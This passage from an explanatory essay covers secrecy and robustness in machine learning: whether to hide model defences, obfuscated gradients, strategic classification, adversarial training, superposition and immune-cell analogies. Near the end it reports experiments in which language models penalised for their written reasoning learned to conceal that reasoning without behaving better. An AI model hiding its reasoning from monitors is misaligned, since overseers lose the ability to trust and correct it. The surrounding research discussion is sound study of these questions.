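| Attacker uses an undefended surrogate | 58.16 | 30.01 |
| Attacker uses a defended surrogate | 34.84 | 36.41 |

Suppose first that the owner has to announce whether the model is defended. The attacker then uses an undefended surrogate against an undefended model and gets 58.16%, or a defended surrogate against a defended model and gets 36.41%. The owner therefore defends the model.

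If the choice is hidden, neither side has a fixed best move. An owner who always defends will face a defended surrogate, and against that surrogate an undefended model does slightly better, at 34.84%. But if the owner switches, the attacker can switch too and get 58.16%, which gives the owner a reason to go back to defending. The owner's best plan is to choose at random, with odds that leave the attacker nothing to gain from either surrogate. Let q be the probability that the model is undefended. The attacker can expect

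- 58.16q + 30.01(1 − q) with an undefended surrogate,
- 34.84q + 36.41(1 − q) with a defended one.

These are equal when 29.72q = 6.40, so q is 21.53%. Either surrogate then gives the attacker 36.07%. By the same calculation, the attacker uses an undefended surrogate 5.28% of the time. Announcing the choice therefore gives the attacker 36.41%, which is 0.34 points more, or 17 of the 5,000 pictures in the ImageNet test.

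Across nine attacks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, disclosure raised the model's error rate by between 0.02 and 1.04 points in 11 of 18 cases and made no difference in the other seven. Each of these games fixes the attack in advance. If the attacker can also choose the attack, disclosure adds nothing to the error rate on CIFAR-10 and 0.18 points on ImageNet. Fenaux and colleagues conclude that transparency can be at odds with security even when the owner reveals very little. Their results support that, but the effect of disclosure is small compared with the effect of the attacks themselves. The attack in the example adds 8.07 points to a defended model's error rate even when the owner has disclosed nothing.

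Much of the cost also arises because defending a model makes it less accurate on ordinary pictures. Defended ImageNet models misclassify 28.34% of them, against 24.22% for undefended models. In the example, the attack with a defended surrogate adds 10.62 points to the error rate of an undefended model and 8.07 to that of a defended one, but the undefended model still ends up slightly ahead because it started with fewer mistakes. If we count only the mistakes that the attack adds, the owner should always defend the model and loses nothing by announcing it. Recounting the published figures this way removes the cost in 7 of the 11 cases. The original count is reasonable because owners do care about ordinary mistakes, but it mixes the benefit of surprising an attacker with the benefit of a more accurate model.

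Hiding which defence a model uses might help more when its owner has several quite different defences to choose from, as Fenaux and colleagues suggest. Suppose the model makes mistakes on 36% of inputs when an attack is prepared for the right defence and 30% when it is prepared for the wrong one. If the owner announces the defence, the error rate is 36%. If the owner secretly tosses a coin to choose between two defences, it averages 33%. Nobody has yet shown that real defences differ enough to produce such a gap.

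### Publishing the odds or the draw

The owner in this game can publish the policy, which is to leave the model undefended 21.53% of the time, but not the draw, which determines whether the model is defended on this occasion. An attacker who knows the policy learns that both surrogates give 36.07%, which doesn't help in choosing between them. Conitzer (2016) explains in *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies* that in every two-player zero-sum game, where one side's gain is the other's loss, the best probabilities to publish are also the best to play in secret. This follows from a theorem that John von Neumann proved in 1928.

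Disclosure hurts the leader in Fenaux and colleagues' version because the leader has to announce a definite choice, which reveals the random draw. Their result is therefore compatible with open design if the draw is treated as the secret key.

Publishing the odds can even help the side that does it when the two sides' interests partly overlap. In Conitzer's example, the first player chooses Up or Down and the second chooses Left or Right. The first number in each pair is the first player's payoff.

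| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| Down | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

Up is better for the first player whatever the second does, so the second expects Up and chooses Left, and each gets 1. If the first player instead makes a binding public promise to choose Down 51% of the time, the second prefers Right, and the first gets 0.49 × 3 + 0.51 × 2 = 2.49 on average. Security planners often face opponents whose losses do not exactly equal the planners' gains. For many of their problems, *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (2014) shows that, under a certain restriction, the best strategy to publish is also an equilibrium strategy when the attacker cannot see it.

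Choosing a model at random and hiding the choice protects the owner only while the attacker has few attempts. If the owner in the ImageNet game chose again for every input, an attacker who tried ten times would have a 91% chance of facing the undefended model at least once. Choosing once and keeping that model would avoid this, but the attacker could then learn from the outcomes which model it was.

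Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) argue in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* that randomness helps attackers who can try repeatedly. A randomised classifier that labels an altered picture correctly 90% of the time will get it right ten times in a row only 35% of the time. A classifier without randomness gives the same answer every time, so resubmitting the same picture gains the attacker nothing. They tested this on a defence that adds random noise to many copies of a picture and takes a majority vote. As the number of attempts rose, the random version became less accurate than a version that reused the same noise.

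Lucas and colleagues also found that randomness contributed little to the robustness of three published defences when the attacker had full access. Two were about as robust with fixed noise as with random noise. The third classified 88% of altered pictures correctly with random noise and 67% with one fixed pattern, but 83% when it alternated between two fixed patterns.

### Mistaking obscurity for strength

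In Fenaux and colleagues' game, owners know how well their models withstand each kind of attack. But hiding a model can leave its owner with a false idea of its strength.

The usual search for adversarial examples follows the network's gradient, which shows how changing each pixel would affect the error. A developer can make the gradient useless without making the model any more robust, for example by adding randomness or a processing step whose gradient is undefined. Pictures that fool the model still exist, but the usual search no longer finds them, so the model looks robust in the developer's own tests. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) named this problem in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*.

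Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted at a leading machine learning conference in 2018, all presented as able to withstand attackers with full access to the model. Seven depended on obfuscated gradients. Using attacks adapted to each defence, the researchers defeated six of the seven completely and the other partially. The two defences that held up were forms of adversarial training, which leaves the gradient usable and may also make networks easier to interpret.

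One of the defeated defences converted the brightness of each pixel into a coarse code. Its developers reported that it classified 50% of altered CIFAR-10 pictures correctly, and 80% when combined with adversarial training. Under the new attack, these figures fell to 0% and 30%. Adversarial training alone reached about 50%, so adding the code made the model weaker. The developers had trained the combined model against an attack that the code had already weakened, so it never learned to resist a strong one.

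Several of the defences relied on random changes to the picture or the network. Athalye and colleagues let the attacker know the probability of each change but not which one would be used. In a zero-sum game, an owner loses nothing under this arrangement. The defences still failed, because a single altered picture could fool the model under almost any of the random changes. In one case, Athalye and colleagues carried out a stronger attack that the developers had dismissed as computationally impossible. Accuracy fell from 32.8% to zero, even though they counted an attack as successful only if it fooled the model ten times out of ten. Hiding the random choice is useful when different choices call for different attacks, as in the ImageNet game, where no surrogate was best against both kinds of model.

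Athalye and colleagues argue that a fair test should at least let the attacker know the model's architecture and training method and send the model inputs, though the weights may stay secret. This is close to Kerckhoffs's principle with the weights as the key, but replacing leaked weights means training a new model, which is much harder than changing a key.

They also reject delay as a measure of robustness, arguing that a model is no more robust if making an adversarial example takes ten seconds instead of one. Defensive complexity also works through delay, but that delay grows with every signal the host adds, whereas a fixed tenfold delay gives very little protection against a computer.

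Athalye and colleagues listed five warning signs that a defence is hiding its gradients. One is that attackers without the model's weights do better than attackers who have them. Another is that the model resists even attackers who may change the picture as much as they like, although such attackers should always succeed. Other researchers then began to treat the absence of these signs as proof that a defence was sound. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) point out in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that the signs do not cover every case, so a defence can show none of them and still be hiding its gradients.

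### When people adapt to a scoring rule

Many models classify people who want a particular result, such as a loan or a place at a school. Unlike the attackers above, many of these people deserve the result, and the institution wants to give it to those who do.

Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, give the example of a school that notices that children from homes with many books do well. If the school uses the number of books at home in admissions, parents who find out can buy an attic full of unread books. Hardt and colleagues model this as a leader-follower game, in which the institution publishes a rule and each applicant then decides whether to change their data. Acceptance is worth 1 and rejection −1, so an applicant who would otherwise be rejected will change their data if doing so costs less than 2 and leads to acceptance.

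Suppose a school wants to admit the children who will do well, that these children come from homes with at least 51 books, and that parents will buy up to 19 books to get a child in. If the school publishes a cutoff of 51, every home with at least 32 books can reach it. If it publishes a cutoff of 70, only homes that started with at least 51 books can reach it, so the school admits exactly the children it wants even though everyone knows the rule. The drawback is that homes with 51 to 69 books have to buy more just to meet the cutoff, a cost that researchers call the social burden.

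Hardt and colleagues show how to learn such a rule efficiently from examples when the cost of a change has a simple form, as it does with books. For arbitrary costs, they prove that even finding an approximately optimal rule is computationally hard. In tests on spam from a Brazilian social network, their method beat a standard classifier even when spammers did only a little gaming.

Hardt and colleagues argue that secrecy "is not a robust solution" to gaming, since the rule may leak and outsiders can often infer it from the decisions. German volunteers tried to reconstruct SCHUFA, the country's secret credit-scoring system, by collecting people's data. Explaining individual decisions can also give a secret rule away. Vadillo, Santana and Lozano (2021) point out in *When and How to Fool Explainable Models (and Humans) with Adversarial Examples* that explanations may reveal sensitive information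 and help an adversary design better attacks. Hardt and colleagues still accept that an institution may sometimes need secrecy to classify people well.

### How a hidden rule can hurt the institution

In *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021) studied what happens when an institution keeps secret a rule designed to withstand gaming. Applicants still adapt, but to an estimate of the rule based on the results of people they know. Ghalme and colleagues define the price of opacity as the institution's error rate when applicants respond to the estimate, minus its error rate when they respond to the real rule. If this difference is positive, the institution would make fewer errors by publishing the rule.

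Small mistakes by applicants can make this loss large. Suppose the school keeps its cutoff of 70 secret and parents think it is 69. Homes with 50 to 68 books buy enough to reach 69, homes that already have 69 buy nothing, and the school rejects all their children. Every qualified child from a home with 51 to 69 books loses a place because of a one-book error. If parents instead think the cutoff is 75, children from homes with 56 or more books still get in. Only those from homes with 51 to 55 lose out, because their parents think they can't reach the cutoff.

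Ghalme and colleagues prove that hiding a decision rule raises its error rate if secrecy changes the result for a large enough share of people. Everyone whose result changes is accepted under the open rule and rejected under the hidden one. Rejecting the qualified people in this group adds errors, while rejecting the unqualified people removes errors that the open rule would have made. The number of unqualified people in the group cannot exceed the open rule's total errors, so secrecy raises the error rate by at least the share of people affected minus twice the open rule's error rate. If the open rule misclassifies 5% of people and secrecy changes the result for 12%, secrecy raises the error rate by at least 2 percentage points.

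One study tested the effect of hiding a lending rule, using 20,222 loan requests from Prosper, an American site where people lend to one another. It trained a rule on six features, such as available credit and the number of credit inquiries, and simulated applicants who each learned the rule from a sample of other people's results. When the samples were small, hiding the rule raised its error rate by about 9 percentage points. The increase was still about 4 points when each applicant had seen 4,096 results, far more than a real applicant is likely to see. When applicants had seen only a few results, the hidden rule rejected roughly half of the qualified people whom the open rule would have accepted. A hidden rule may therefore be especially unfair to people with few connections.

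These figures depend on several simplifications. The applicants were simulated, and the correct answers were the site's own credit grades, not records of who repaid. The institution also kept using a rule designed for applicants who know it. Ghalme and colleagues show that an institution could learn a good rule despite the secrecy if it could predict how applicants would misjudge the rule and adjust for their mistakes. But secrecy makes applicants' behaviour hard to predict.

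Hiding the rule can also reduce errors. In one of their simulations, with two overlapping groups of people, the hidden rule made fewer errors than the open one however much the applicants learned. We would expect this wherever an open rule lets in many unqualified people. A bank that faces mostly fraudsters is closer to the zero-sum game, where it shares no interest with applicants that would make openness useful.

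Institutions often publish old rules and hide the current one, as when a university releases last year's cutoff. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (Shao, Xie and Yang, 2025) studies applicants who arrive one after another and respond to a weighted average of past rules, while the institution changes its rule as it learns from each decision. In some conditions, hiding the current rule can multiply the number of mistakes by about 1/(1 − γ), where γ is between 0 and 1 and is higher when people remember old rules for longer. If γ is 0.9, the institution makes about ten times as many mistakes. In other conditions, the multiplier is the largest number of different profiles that applicants can make look the same. These are worst cases for institutions that never choose at random, so typical losses may be much smaller.

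### Revealing part of the rule

An institution can also publish part of its rule. The survey *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality* (2025) describes a scheme that releases information gradually, so that qualified people learn enough to pass without unqualified people learning enough to cheat.

*Ambiguous Strategic Classification* (Hikri and Rosenfeld, 2026) proposes a simpler method, in which the institution announces several possible rules but does not say which one it will use. For example, a firm might tell applicants that its coding interview will test either problem-solving or knowledge of algorithms. An applicant who is strong in both is ready for either test. One who is strong in only one has to prepare for the other as well, and may decide it is not worth the effort.

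If applicants are cautious and change their data only when the change would satisfy every rule on the institution's list, each added rule discourages some people from adapting. This helps the institution if most of those people are unqualified and hurts it if most are qualified, so the best list is neither the shortest nor the longest possible.

In a test on artificial data, a rule that ignored gaming classified 62.9% of people correctly, and a published rule that anticipated gaming classified 88.4% correctly. Announcing two possible rules, only one of which was used to decide, raised this to 94.5%, and announcing three raised it to 99.2%. Each rule was a straight line dividing the accepted from the rejected, and no single line could separate the two groups in this data. With three rules, the two extra lines let the institution approximate the real boundary by changing how people behaved.

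The data suited the method because Hikri and Rosenfeld generated the correct answers from three straight lines. On a second artificial dataset, accuracy also rose with the number of rules, while the social burden first fell and then rose moderately. On real American employment data with simulated behaviour, the method did no better than a simpler alternative when the institution could be only slightly vague.

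The benefit also depends on applicants not finding out which rule is in force. If the interview tests algorithms every year, applicants will soon prepare only for algorithms. The firm could change the topic at random each year, but an applicant who is strong in only one subject could reapply until that subject came up.

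## Whether attack-resistant neural networks are easier to interpret

When Athalye and colleagues attacked nine defences, adversarial training was the only kind that held up. It is also the closest machine learning comes to evolution under attack, because the network keeps adjusting to an adversary that looks for its current weaknesses. Most of the evidence suggests that adversarially trained image classifiers are easier to interpret than ordinary ones, which counts against the idea that attacks make systems unreadable.

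### How adversarial training works

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, set out the standard version. The developer first fixes how far an attacker may change a picture, for example by at most 4 of the 255 brightness steps in each pixel. Training then repeats three steps:

1. Take a small batch of labelled pictures and change each one at random within the limit.
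2. Attack each picture by moving every pixel slightly in the direction that increases the error, and pull back any pixel that has gone past the limit. Do this several times.
3. Adjust the weights to reduce the error on the altered pictures, keeping the original labels.

In mathematical terms, the algorithm looks for the weights θ that minimise the average of the worst-case error, or

min over θ of E[ max over δ of L(x + δ, y; θ) ],

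where x is a picture, y its label, δ a permitted change and L the error. The attack has to be worked out afresh each time because the weights keep changing. With ten rounds in step 2, each adjustment takes about eleven gradient calculations where ordinary training takes one.

The resulting networks are usually less accurate on ordinary pictures, as Fenaux and colleagues found for the defended models in their comparison. Adversarial training can improve accuracy when there is very little training data, but Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues found in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018) that it lowers accuracy when there is more.

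### Strong features and weak ones

Tsipras and colleagues explained the loss with an artificial task. Each input has a label, +1 or −1, and consists of d + 1 numbers, or features. The first feature equals the label 95% of the time and its opposite otherwise. Each of the others, the weak features, follows a bell curve with variance 1 and a mean of η times the label. If η is 3/√d and d is 10,000, then η is 0.03, and the sign of any one weak feature matches the label only about 51% of the time.

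The average of the weak features also has mean η, but its standard deviation is only 1/√d, so its mean lies three standard deviations on the correct side of zero. This gives the average the right sign 99.87% of the time. An ordinary training algorithm will rely on it, because 99.87% is better than 95%.

Now an attacker shifts every weak feature by 2η towards the wrong label. The mean moves from η to −η, three standard deviations on the wrong side, and accuracy falls to 0.13%. With 10,000 weak features the shift is only 0.06, much smaller than the random variation in each feature. To reverse the strong feature, the attacker would have to move it by more than 1. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is right 95% of the time with or without the attack.

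In the setting Tsipras and colleagues analyze, no classifier can be highly accurate on both ordinary and attacked inputs. An attacked input whose strong feature is correct looks exactly like an ordinary input with the opposite label whose strong feature is wrong. Ordinary inputs of that kind make up 5% of the total, so a classifier that is 99% accurate on ordinary inputs gets at least four-fifths of that 5% right. It must then misclassify at least four-fifths of the attacked inputs that look the same. Tsipras and colleagues prove that its accuracy under attack cannot exceed 19%.

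In a photograph, the weak features would be faint patterns spread over thousands of pixels, and the strong one might be the outline of an ear. People do not notice changes within the attacker's limit, so they cannot rely on patterns that such changes erase. Adversarial training stops the network from using those patterns too, so its remaining features are more like the ones people use. This argument holds only if the limit is set below what people notice, and some of the remaining features may still mean nothing to a person.

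Tsipras and colleagues tested the idea with a simple classifier that tells handwritten 5s from 7s by adding up weighted pixels. After ordinary training, it gave weight even to pixels that were barely correlated with the label. After adversarial training, it ignored every pixel whose correlation with the label fell below a threshold. Ordinary training on only the informative pixels also produced a robust classifier. A person trying to understand either robust classifier has fewer pixels to consider.

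The weak features may also explain why an attack built on a substitute model often works on its target, since two networks trained on similar data will learn similar ones. *Trustworthy AI Suffers from Invariance Conflicts and Causality is The Solution* (2026) still treats the conflict between robustness and accuracy as unresolved, and traces it to shortcuts that predict the label in the training data but fail when conditions change.

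### What the pictures show

A saliency map shows what an image classifier responds to by drawing its gradient as a picture, in which the brightest pixels are those that would affect the error most. Tsipras and colleagues found that the maps of ordinary networks look like noise, while those of adversarially trained networks show edges and outlines. They also made adversarial examples by following the gradient well beyond the limit used in training. An ordinary network's examples still looked like noisy copies of the original image, but a robust network's often looked like members of another class. They judged these pictures by eye and described the experiments as "only exploratory".

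In *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) studied the representation, the list of numbers that a network computes just before its final decision. They trained the same kind of network with and without adversarial training on photographs in nine broad classes, and got nearly identical results when they repeated the work on all 1,000 ImageNet classes.

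Researchers altered one of two unrelated photographs until a network's representation of it was close to that of the other. With an ordinary network, the altered photograph still looked like the original. With a robust network, it came to resemble the other photograph. This worked even for kinds of pictures that were absent from the training data.

Engstrom and colleagues then picked one number in the representation and altered a picture to raise it as far as possible. In robust networks this produced recognisable patterns, and the same pattern appeared whether they started from a photograph or from random noise. The real photographs that raised the number most also contained the pattern. By stopping the process early, they could add stripes or red limbs to an animal that had none. In ordinary networks the results mostly looked meaningless, and the usual methods for making them clearer helped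 only a little.

One of these tests did not rely on visual judgment. The researchers limited how far a photograph could change and measured how close its representation could get to the target. For the robust network, it stayed far away until the limit was much larger than the one used in training. But this mainly confirms that small changes to a picture no longer cause large changes inside the network, which is close to what the training aimed at. It does not show that people can interpret the representation, and the evidence for that is the researchers' own impression of the pictures. A stronger test would compare how well people can predict the mistakes of networks trained with and without adversarial training, or find faults planted in them.

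Recognisable features also don't show how the network computes them. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) used adversarial training to compare the simplicity of a network's representations with the size of its circuits, the sets of connected parts that carry out a computation. It found that the two diverged depending on a threshold, so a network with simple features could still need large circuits to produce them. The finding that adversarially trained networks have cleaner saliency maps has held up better. *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* (2026) accepts it and tries to explain it.

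Saliency maps also bear on whether readable systems are easier to exploit. For small changes, a classifier's score for a class is roughly

f(x) ≈ f(x₀) + w · (x − x₀),

where x₀ is the original picture and w is the gradient. The largest entries of w mark the pixels that matter most, so w explains the decision. Moving the picture against w also lowers the score fastest, so, as Liu, Du and colleagues (2020) point out in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses*, the explanation doubles as an attack. But an attacker's program can use a gradient that looks like noise to people just as easily as one that shows the outline of a dog, so the robust network gives nothing away by being more readable. It is also harder to fool.

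Less work has tested the reverse, whether more interpretable networks resist attacks better. Pan and Zhang (2021), in *The Definitions of Interpretability and Learning of Interpretable Models*, trained networks one layer at a time and had a person keep only the units that responded to something meaningful. These networks resisted attacks better than ordinary ones. The training also rewarded units for staying inactive most of the time, which might explain some of the gain.

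### Robust networks may have to be larger

A network that stops using easy patterns may need a more complicated way to get the right answer. *Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds With Simplicity* (Nakkiran, 2019) proves that this happens on some specially constructed tasks.

In one of Nakkiran's classification tasks, the label is +1 or −1, and each input number equals the label 51% of the time and its opposite 49% of the time. With 100,000 numbers, their sum averages 2,000 in the direction of the label, with a standard deviation of about 316, so its sign almost always matches the label. An attacker who can change each number by up to 0.5 can move the sum by 50,000 and reverse its sign. Random changes of up to the same size would typically move it by only about 91, so a classifier that uses the sum is robust to noise but not to attack. Nakkiran proves that every classifier that only adds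 up weighted inputs will fail on a sizeable share of attacked inputs. Rounding each number to +1 or −1 before adding undoes the attack. On this task, unlike that of Tsipras and colleagues, a classifier can be both accurate and robust, but it has to be slightly more complex.

Robustness can also require enormous complexity. In another task, the input contains a string of bits and an extra number that faintly signals the answer. A simple classifier can always be right by reading the extra number. If an attacker erases it, the classifier must work out the answer from the bits, and Nakkiran chose a rule so hard that the time this takes grows exponentially with the length of the string. The extra number is an "easy but fragile" feature, much like the redness that makes a bird peck at an infected ant. Nakkiran concedes that such a hard rule is unlikely to occur in nature.

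Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved a more general result about size. Let n be the number of training examples, d the number of values in each input and p the number of adjustable parameters in the model, which in a neural network are mostly its weights. Let L be the model's sensitivity, the most its output can change per unit of change in the input. If the labels are partly random and the model fits them more closely than that randomness should allow, then, leaving out constants and logarithms,

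L ≥ √(nd/p).

A model with about n parameters can fit n examples with d inputs each, but its sensitivity is then at least √d, or 28 for a picture with 784 pixels. Reducing the sensitivity to about 1 takes about nd parameters.

The proof starts from the fact that when the number of dimensions d is large, a function with low sensitivity L gives nearly the same output for almost every input. The chance that any one such function fits n partly random labels is therefore at most about e^(−nd/L²). A model with p parameters can represent roughly eᵖ different functions, so the chance that at least one of them fits is at most about e^(p − nd/L²). That chance is negligible unless p is at least about nd/L².

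Bubeck and Sellke compared the law with the experiments of Mądry and colleagues on 60,000 handwritten digits. Pictures of digits vary in far fewer ways than their pixel count suggests. If their effective dimension is 15 to 150, the law requires roughly one to ten million parameters. In the experiments, accuracy under attack jumped from about 10% to 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached about 95% at three million. For ImageNet, the same reasoning gives 10 to 100 billion parameters, while the robust networks of the time had 100 million to 1 billion. Bubeck and Sellke call these comparisons highly speculative, and note that developers can avoid the law's requirement by stopping training before the network starts to fit the randomness in the labels.

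Later work has supported and extended the mathematics. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) removed the assumption about how the inputs are distributed, and *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (2026) covers models with several outputs and data in which each example depends on the one before. In experiments on more recent image classifiers, *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) found that robustness to four gradient-based attacks rose with the complexity of the function a network computes, but the pattern did not hold for an attack that uses only the model's scores.

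A larger model need not be harder to understand, though. Bubeck and Sellke show that about nd parameters are sufficient by describing a model that stores every training example. Given a new input, it returns the label of any stored example nearby, scaled down with distance. For the handwritten digits, this model would have about 47 million parameters, but it would be easy to understand. It would be a poor classifier, since it returns nothing for an input far from every example, but it shows that the number of parameters is a poor measure of how hard a model is to understand. Nakkiran's rounding step is just as easy to follow. His exponentially hard rule is unreadable because it may have no description shorter than a full list of its answers.

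### Superposition

A larger network might be easier to interpret because it has room to keep its features apart. Many researchers think of a feature as a direction in the space of a layer's activity, so that a layer registers fur, for example, when its activity points partly in the fur direction. A layer of 100 neurons can have only 100 directions at right angles to one another, but many more that are nearly at right angles. Networks appear to use these extra directions to represent more features than they have neurons, which is called superposition. This works as long as only a few features are present at once, because the overlaps between directions then add up to very little. But it also means that a single neuron takes part in many features, so it has no single meaning for a person to find.

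Superposition could also make a network easy to fool. Suppose two neurons must track the evidence for four classes, A, B, C and D. One neuron stores the evidence for A minus C, and the other stores the evidence for B minus D. If an input has evidence of 0.5 for A, 0.3 for B and 0.1 each for C and D, the neurons hold 0.4 and 0.2, so the network correctly answers A.

An attacker who can change each piece of evidence by 0.06 lowers A and D and raises B and C. The neurons now hold 0.44 − 0.16 = 0.28 and 0.36 − 0.04 = 0.32, so the network answers B. The evidence still favours A by 0.44 to 0.36, and a network with four neurons would have answered A. Half of the attack's effect came through C and D, which are irrelevant to the choice between A and B. This may be why adversarial changes to photographs look like noise.

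*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) first reported that a small network becomes more vulnerable as it packs more features into each neuron, but left open how much this matters in practice. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, argue that this packing may be the main cause of adversarial examples. They trained 30 small networks to compress 100 features into 20 neurons and then recover them. The more rarely each feature appeared, the more features a network packed in and the easier it was to fool, except for a dip when the features settled into pairs pointing in opposite directions. Adversarial training reduced how many features the networks stored. In one comparison, features overlapped about twice as much on average in an ordinary network as in a robust one.

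In real networks, Gorton and Lewis could not change superposition directly, or even measure it. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to approximate a layer's activity as a sum of a few features from a long list, and assumed that heavier superposition makes the approximation less accurate. Among ImageNet classifiers trained against attacks of different strengths, the approximation was more accurate for the more robust ones. Attacks also increased the number of active features, from an average of 126 to 351 in the last stage of the network under the stronger of two attacks.

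This fits their argument, but the causes are hard to separate. A network that has lost its weak features will be easier to rewrite, and it may be robust because the lost features were easy to shift, whether or not they overlapped. A survey, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), also objects that the rewriting measure has untested confounds, which limit what it can show about overlap.

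Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, made a more precise prediction. In a network like the one with two neurons and four classes, the overlaps determine exactly which change to the input is the most effective attack. They calculated this change in advance and compared it with the attack that a standard search finds, using cosine similarity, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated.

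| Classes | Neurons | Match with the predicted attack | Match with a random change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2 | 0.97 | 0.00 |
| 30 | 10 | 0.96 | 0.00 |
| 90 | 30 | 0.92 | 0.00 |

As separately trained networks arranged their features more similarly, the share of attacks that transferred between them rose from 5% to 98%. Image classifiers with a deliberately narrow layer also showed the predicted structure. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is enough to create adversarial examples but is not their only source. In the task of Tsipras and colleagues, the vulnerability clearly has another source, since the weak features can be attacked even though each is represented by its own number.

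Other tests complicate the idea that adversarial training works by undoing superposition. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) counted a network's effective features with a measure from information theory and found that adversarial training does not always reduce them. Whether it did depended on how complex the task was compared with the network's capacity. Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, found that when the number does fall, the features a network dropped had overlapped with others more than the features it kept had.

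Superposition is unavoidable in large language models. According to Stevinson and colleagues, Meta's open-weight model Llama 3 8B chooses among more than 128,000 word pieces using a layer of only 4,096 numbers. Gorton and Lewis reason that if superposition causes much of such a model's vulnerability, making the model robust would sacrifice some of the capacity that superposition provides, but would also make the model easier to interpret.

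It remains a conjecture that attack-resistant language models are easier to interpret, because the readability experiments used image classifiers. The explanation based on strong and weak features also applies poorly to text. A pixel can change by an amount too small to see, but a word either changes or stays the same, and people who attack language models mostly add text that anyone can read. There is no particular reason to expect that training a model to resist such text would make it discard the features that people do not use.

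### The same weakness in immune cells

T cells, the immune cells that check other cells for signs of infection, face a problem much like the one Tsipras and colleagues constructed. Receptors on a T cell's surface bind to protein fragments called ligands. Foreign ligands tend to stay attached longer than the body's own but may be far outnumbered by them. The cell cannot measure each attachment separately, so it has to act on totals. In experiments, adding ligands that bind slightly too briefly to trigger a response can stop a T cell from responding to foreign ones, an effect called antagonism.

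Rademaker, Bengio and François (2019), in *Attack and defence in cellular decision-making*, showed that this corresponds mathematically to an adversarial example. Their model cell computes a score,

T = Σ Lᵢτᵢᴺ / Σ Lᵢτᵢᵐ,

where Lᵢ is the number of ligands of type i and τᵢ is the time they stay attached. (The full formula also allows for different rates of attachment.) The powers N and m depend on kinetic proofreading, the delay mechanism that Frank used in his example of a receptor. When N is 1 and m is 0, the score is the average binding time, and a crowd of very weak ligands drags it down just as the many shifted weak features drag down the average in the classifier. Rademaker and colleagues applied a standard attack from machine learning to this simple cell, and the attack consisted largely of filling empty receptors with ligands that hardly bind at all.

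The table shows an example with 100 foreign ligands that bind for 6 units of time, in a cell that should respond to ligands that bind for more than 3. The figures are scores divided by the threshold, so the cell responds when a figure exceeds 1.

| Ligands present | N = 1, m = 0 | N = 2, m = 1 | N = 4, m = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign ligands alone | 2.00 | 2.00 | 4.00 |
| Plus 1,000 that bind for 0.1 | 0.21 | 1.72 | 3.99 |
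| Plus 1,000 that bind for 1 | 0.48 | 0.96 | 3.15 |
| Plus 1,000 that bind for 2.9 | 1.06 | 1.14 | 1.85 |

Proofreading raises the binding times to higher powers, which greatly reduces the effect of brief attachments. In the right-hand column, the weakest ligands therefore have almost no effect, and the most damaging ones bind for nearly as long as a ligand must to be recognized as foreign. Rademaker and colleagues note that the strongest antagonists of real T cells also bind for just under the threshold and can even trigger a weak response. Some HIV variants may escape T cells by producing such ligands.

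The researchers then tried the remedy on a small neural network that tells 3s from 7s. Before a picture reaches the network, a filter replaces each pixel's brightness x, between 0 and 1, with x⁵/(x⁵ + 0.5⁵). A black pixel that an attacker has brightened to 0.2 becomes 0.01, while a stroke pixel at 0.9 becomes 0.95. The filter removed the effect of an attack that changed every pixel by 0.2, much as Nakkiran's rounding step does.

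It also flattens the gradient, so it could mislead a gradient-based test, like the defences that Athalye and colleagues defeated. After adding a second filter that averages neighbouring pixels, Rademaker and colleagues also ran an attack that turned single pixels fully on or off, starting with those that affected the score most. The attack still succeeded, but the altered digits in their examples were ambiguous to people too. One that began as a 0 and ended up classified as a 1 looked like the Greek letter φ.

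The parallel between the cell and the classifier has limits. Handwritten digits are nearly black and white, so the filter destroys little information, whereas a photograph depends on its greys. The cell model also treats all receptors as equivalent, and Rademaker and colleagues state that such a cell cannot resist antagonism perfectly. Still, in both the cell and the classifier, the defence adds a step that discards weak evidence, and a person can follow that step easily. When earlier researchers used simulated evolution to design immune classifiers, the simplest ones suffered from strong antagonism. The simulation produced resistant cells only after the researchers changed what it selected for, much as adversarial training changes a neural network's training objective.

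## Why machine learning models are opaque

Ordinary image classifiers are opaque even though they are not trained against adversaries, and adversarial training seems to make them easier to interpret. Adversaries could still explain why other models are opaque, but only under demanding conditions. An adversary would have to use a model's internals, by reading them or by trial and error, and gain from exploiting what it found. Training would then have to make the internals harder to use, even though it could simply remove the weakness.

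The training of large language models doesn't fit this description. For most of its training, a language model predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) in ordinary text, while an algorithm adjusts its weights to make the correct token more probable. Nobody in this process gains from the model's mistakes. Developers later train the model to resist people who try to trick it into giving harmful answers. These people are adversaries, but they mostly work through the text they send in, and training gives the model the same reward for refusing them whether the computation behind the refusal is simple or tangled.

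Adversarial training of image classifiers comes closer, but the attacks it uses don't require anyone to understand the weights, so a network would gain no protection by becoming harder to understand.

Training can make a model more opaque when developers monitor its reasoning. Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers check that text for signs of deception. Experiments have found that penalising a model for the reasoning it writes can lead it to conceal its reasoning without behaving better. This affects what the model writes, but the internals of neural networks were hard to interpret long before anyone monitored them.

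### Causes that need no adversary

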